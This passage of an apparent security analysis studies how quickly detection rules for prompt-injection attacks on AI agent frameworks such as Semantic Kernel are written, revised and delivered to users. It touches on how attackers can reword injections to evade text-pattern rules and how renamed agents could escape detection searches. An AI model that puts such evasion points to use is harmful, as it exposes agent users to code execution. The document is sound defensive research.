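These rules detect behaviour, so they don't need to recognise the injected prompt. A company that already watched for agents starting unexpected programs might have caught an attack on either flaw before anyone knew the flaw existed, in which case the repair time would have been zero. However, Microsoft's searches find the agent partly by looking for the framework's name in a file path or command, so they could miss an agent whose developers had named everything differently.

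A late rule can still be useful because defenders can run it on old records. Patching closes a flaw but doesn't show whether someone exploited it earlier. Microsoft therefore advises customers to investigate the whole "vulnerable window", from the day they installed a vulnerable version to the day they upgraded.

As written, though, Microsoft's searches cover only the past 30 days. A company that ran them on 7 May would have looked back to 7 April, 60 days after the official record of the .NET flaw. To check the full period, it would have needed a wider search and its older records.

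### How quickly attackers and users act

There is no good evidence that anyone attacked the Semantic Kernel flaws before ATR's rules came out. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation of the .NET flaw as of 9 February or of the Python flaw as of 20 February. CraftedSignal's *AI Agent Frameworks Vulnerable to RCE via Prompt Injection* (2026), in the version updated on 21 July, did not mark either flaw as on CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. That list can miss attacks, but without a known attack, nobody can show that ATR's rules stopped one or that their delay let one through.

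Attackers have moved much faster on PraisonAI, another agent framework. *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave*, a blog post by the security company SecureW2, reports that a scanner probed for a flaw in PraisonAI 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed. Sysdig, another security company, recorded the probe on a honeypot, a decoy system set up to attract attackers. SecureW2 calls this the fastest documented case for an AI framework, so it isn't typical. The probe shows that someone was looking for vulnerable systems, but not that they had broken into one.

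ATR's two and a quarter hours can't be compared directly with those 3 hours and 44 minutes, because ATR's time starts with the arrival of the test cases, four days after Microsoft's post. An attacker who acted on the post as quickly as the PraisonAI scanner would have had more than three days before the rules existed. SecureW2 also says that attackers were already using a flaw in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, when Microsoft disclosed it. Even a rule released at the moment of disclosure would have come after those attacks began.

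How much protection the Semantic Kernel rules added depends on how many users had upgraded by 11 May, and nobody seems to have published that figure. Suppose half of the users who were still vulnerable upgraded every 30 days after 6 February. The share still exposed to the .NET flaw when ATR released its rule would have been

2^(−94/30) ≈ 11%.

If it took 180 days for half of them to upgrade, the share would have been about 70%. If every user had run a rule that stopped half of attacks, it would therefore have prevented about 6 successful attacks per 100 in the first case and 35 in the second.

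The risk to those remaining users probably grew in May, when Microsoft published a post that explained how the attacks worked and came with a deliberately vulnerable agent for readers to practise on. A rule that appeared four days after the post could still have come in time for someone who had ignored the February records.

ATR's rules gave attackers little new information. When the rules came out, Microsoft had already described the flaws in far more detail, and fixes had been available for at least 81 days. The danger is greater when a rule comes out before the patch, as with the TippingPoint filters.

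### How long maintainers take to correct a rule

ATR's two-hour figure comes from one case that the project chose to publicise. The best broader public evidence is still the rule histories that Long and Evans traced. Among rules whose logic changed, the median first revision came after about two months in Sigma and five months in Splunk's collection.

Both figures measure the time from a rule's first appearance in the public collection to its first revision there. They don't measure how quickly maintainers respond to evasion, because the count doesn't start when someone discovers a missed attack. They also exclude rules that nobody revised. Many first revisions have nothing to do with missed attacks. A maintainer may have wanted fewer false alarms, or a field name in the logs may have changed. Neither figure includes the time it takes to deliver the revised rule to users.

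A long period without revision is just as hard to interpret. Of the rules at least three years old, 33% in Sigma and 38% in Splunk's collection had never had their logic changed. Some of these rules may be sound, and others may have failed without anyone noticing. Maintainers did change about 30% of the older rules in each collection more than two years after the rules appeared.

Long and Evans also had a language model infer the purpose of each revision from the rule's text. In Sigma, it judged that 41% of revisions widened a rule's coverage and 30% reduced false alarms. Exclusions steadily accumulate, but these figures are more encouraging, since maintainers who rarely remove an exclusion may still widen the rule elsewhere.

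The time between successive revisions is more informative about repair:

| Two successive revisions | Median gap in Sigma | Median gap in Splunk's collection |
|---|---|---|
| Both reduce false alarms | 32 days | 110 days |
| Both widen coverage | 125 days | 187 days |
| First widens, second reduces false alarms | 44 days | 21 days |
| First reduces false alarms, second widens | 74 days | 68 days |

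Long and Evans think false alarms prompt quick fixes because users encounter them within days or weeks, while maintainers widen rules more slowly, as they learn of new threats. The time between revisions doesn't measure repair time, because a revision that widens a rule may respond to a new attack technique rather than an evasion of the old rule. But if misses take longer to surface than false alarms, even a project with quick maintainers could be slow to fix the misses that attackers exploit.

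No comparable repair history seems to be public for rules that vendors keep private. In a rare case with known start and end dates, a broad exception in Cortex XDR took roughly seven months to fix after InfoGuard reported it. That is much longer than ATR's two hours, but one bad case can't show how long ordinary repairs take, and vendors are unlikely to publicise those.

### Getting a corrected rule to users

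ATR users receive corrections at different speeds. ATR's container, a packaged copy of the software, fetches the latest published rules. A company that has exported the patterns to its own log-search system gets no corrections until it exports them again. Old copies can last for years, as they did in the public YARA collections.

Frequent releases also don't guarantee users. devops-actions' *ATR* (2026), a catalogue entry for the add-on that runs ATR in GitHub projects, describes an April 2026 release of 314 rules that the project's pipeline published automatically. The entry counted zero repositories using the add-on. Even an instant correction might therefore have reached nobody through the add-on, though the count may not include private projects and ATR is also distributed in other ways.

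The pipeline on the Agent Threat Rules (ATR) website ends with "Every engine updates," but Gen Digital refused to automate those updates for Sage, its security software for AI agents. Lin's proposed change to Sage, *threats*, included a script to convert ATR's rules, a weekly job to run the script, and seven new rules. The reviewer accepted the script for manual use but rejected the weekly job, even though Lin had switched it off by default.

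The job would have given ATR's software package and another outside tool permission to write to Sage's code repository. An attacker who compromised either could have bypassed Gen Digital's review and changed the rules that protect its customers. Automatic updates reach users sooner, but they make every user depend on the security of the project that sends them, and ATR has one maintainer.

Manual review can take a long time. Lin removed the weekly job and made the other changes the reviewer had asked for, but the proposal was still open in mid-June, more than a month after ATR released its Semantic Kernel rules. Accepted rules can also wait to ship. An earlier set of ATR rules entered Sage's code on 11 May, but when the reviewer wrote about the second proposal, he still expected the useful rules from that set to ship in the next release. Counting delivery as complete when Gen Digital accepted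 the rules would therefore have been premature.

Fast delivery can also spread mistakes. Long and Evans found 383 cases in Sigma in which a change to a rule's structure was undone in the very next revision. About 45% of these reversals came within 24 hours, but the median was 114.5 hours. If a weekly sync runs at a random time, the chance that it picks up a change lasting 24 hours is

24 / 168 ≈ 14%,

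compared with 68% for one lasting 114.5 hours. Not every reversal corrects a mistake, since maintainers sometimes switch between two ways of writing the same condition. In one Splunk rule, however, a stray word accidentally changed what the rule matched until the next revision. A user who waited a few days before installing updates would avoid some errors of this kind but would also wait longer for real repairs.

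### Rules written by software

Automation can speed up correction by drafting a rule as soon as someone reports an attack. According to ATR's website, two pipelines run every day, one scanning for new attacks and the other collecting published vulnerabilities. When a language model detects a new attack, the system turns the finding into a regular expression, which cuts the time for the check from 500 milliseconds to 5. This process expanded the pack from 462 rules to 652.

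Rewording an attack is more likely to evade the new rule than the language model detection it was converted from. This may help explain why ATR's recall on outside tests barely changed as its rule pack grew.

Gen Digital's review is a rare record of errors in quickly released rules. The reviewer sent back three of the seven rules Lin proposed because they would fire on ordinary programming work. One of the three came from ATR's rule for the .NET flaw in Semantic Kernel, which Lin had split into five for Sage. The reviewer found that this one of the five matched language common in documentation and error messages, including Sage's own.

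ATR had tested the original rules on 432 harmless samples and found no false alarms. Even if those samples had been typical, that result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7%, or up to about 70 false alarms a day for an agent that handles 10,000 harmless items daily. The reviewer suspected that the samples didn't resemble the work of Sage's users, who write code with AI agents.

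He also required tests for every rule, partly because writing harmless examples quickly reveals false alarms. Lin dropped the three rules and added nine test cases for the other four. The review delayed the useful rules but kept three bad ones away from Sage's customers. Seven rules are too few to establish a general error rate, and Lin doesn't say how much of the drafting was done by software.

Research also suggests that human knowledge still helps automated rule writing. CTI-REALM, a benchmark from Microsoft, tests how well AI agents write detection rules. Workflow tips written by people closed about a third of the gap between a smaller model and a much larger one, mainly by helping the smaller model identify the attack technique. The four machine-drafted rules that Sigma accepted show that software can write rules good enough for a careful project, but they are little evidence of how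 many drafts fail.

Automation could help more by finding attacks that rules miss than by writing rules faster. In the earlier example, discovering the miss 20 days sooner helped more than cutting the time to correct the rule from 10 days to two hours. A project could have a language model vary known attacks every day and report the variants its rules no longer catch. But if the project published those reports before users had the corrected rules, attackers could use them too.

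### What studies of disclosed flaws can say about rules

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on fully disclosed software flaws started sooner but ended sooner. Whether publishing a detection rule would have the same effect depends on what ends the attacks.

Installing the patch stops attacks that exploit a flaw like those in Semantic Kernel. If a published rule draws attention to the flaw and persuades more companies to upgrade, attackers may start earlier but also run out of targets earlier. The finding could apply fairly well to such flaws, provided the patch exists when the rule is published.

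No patch ends ordinary prompt injection attacks. Publishing a text pattern might make attackers reword their attacks sooner, but a corrected pattern stops only the new wording, and only for users who have received it. Attackers can then change the wording again without finding another flaw. Publishing a rule could therefore make these attacks start earlier, as in the study, without also making them end earlier, unless the companies that read the rule also limit what their agents can do.
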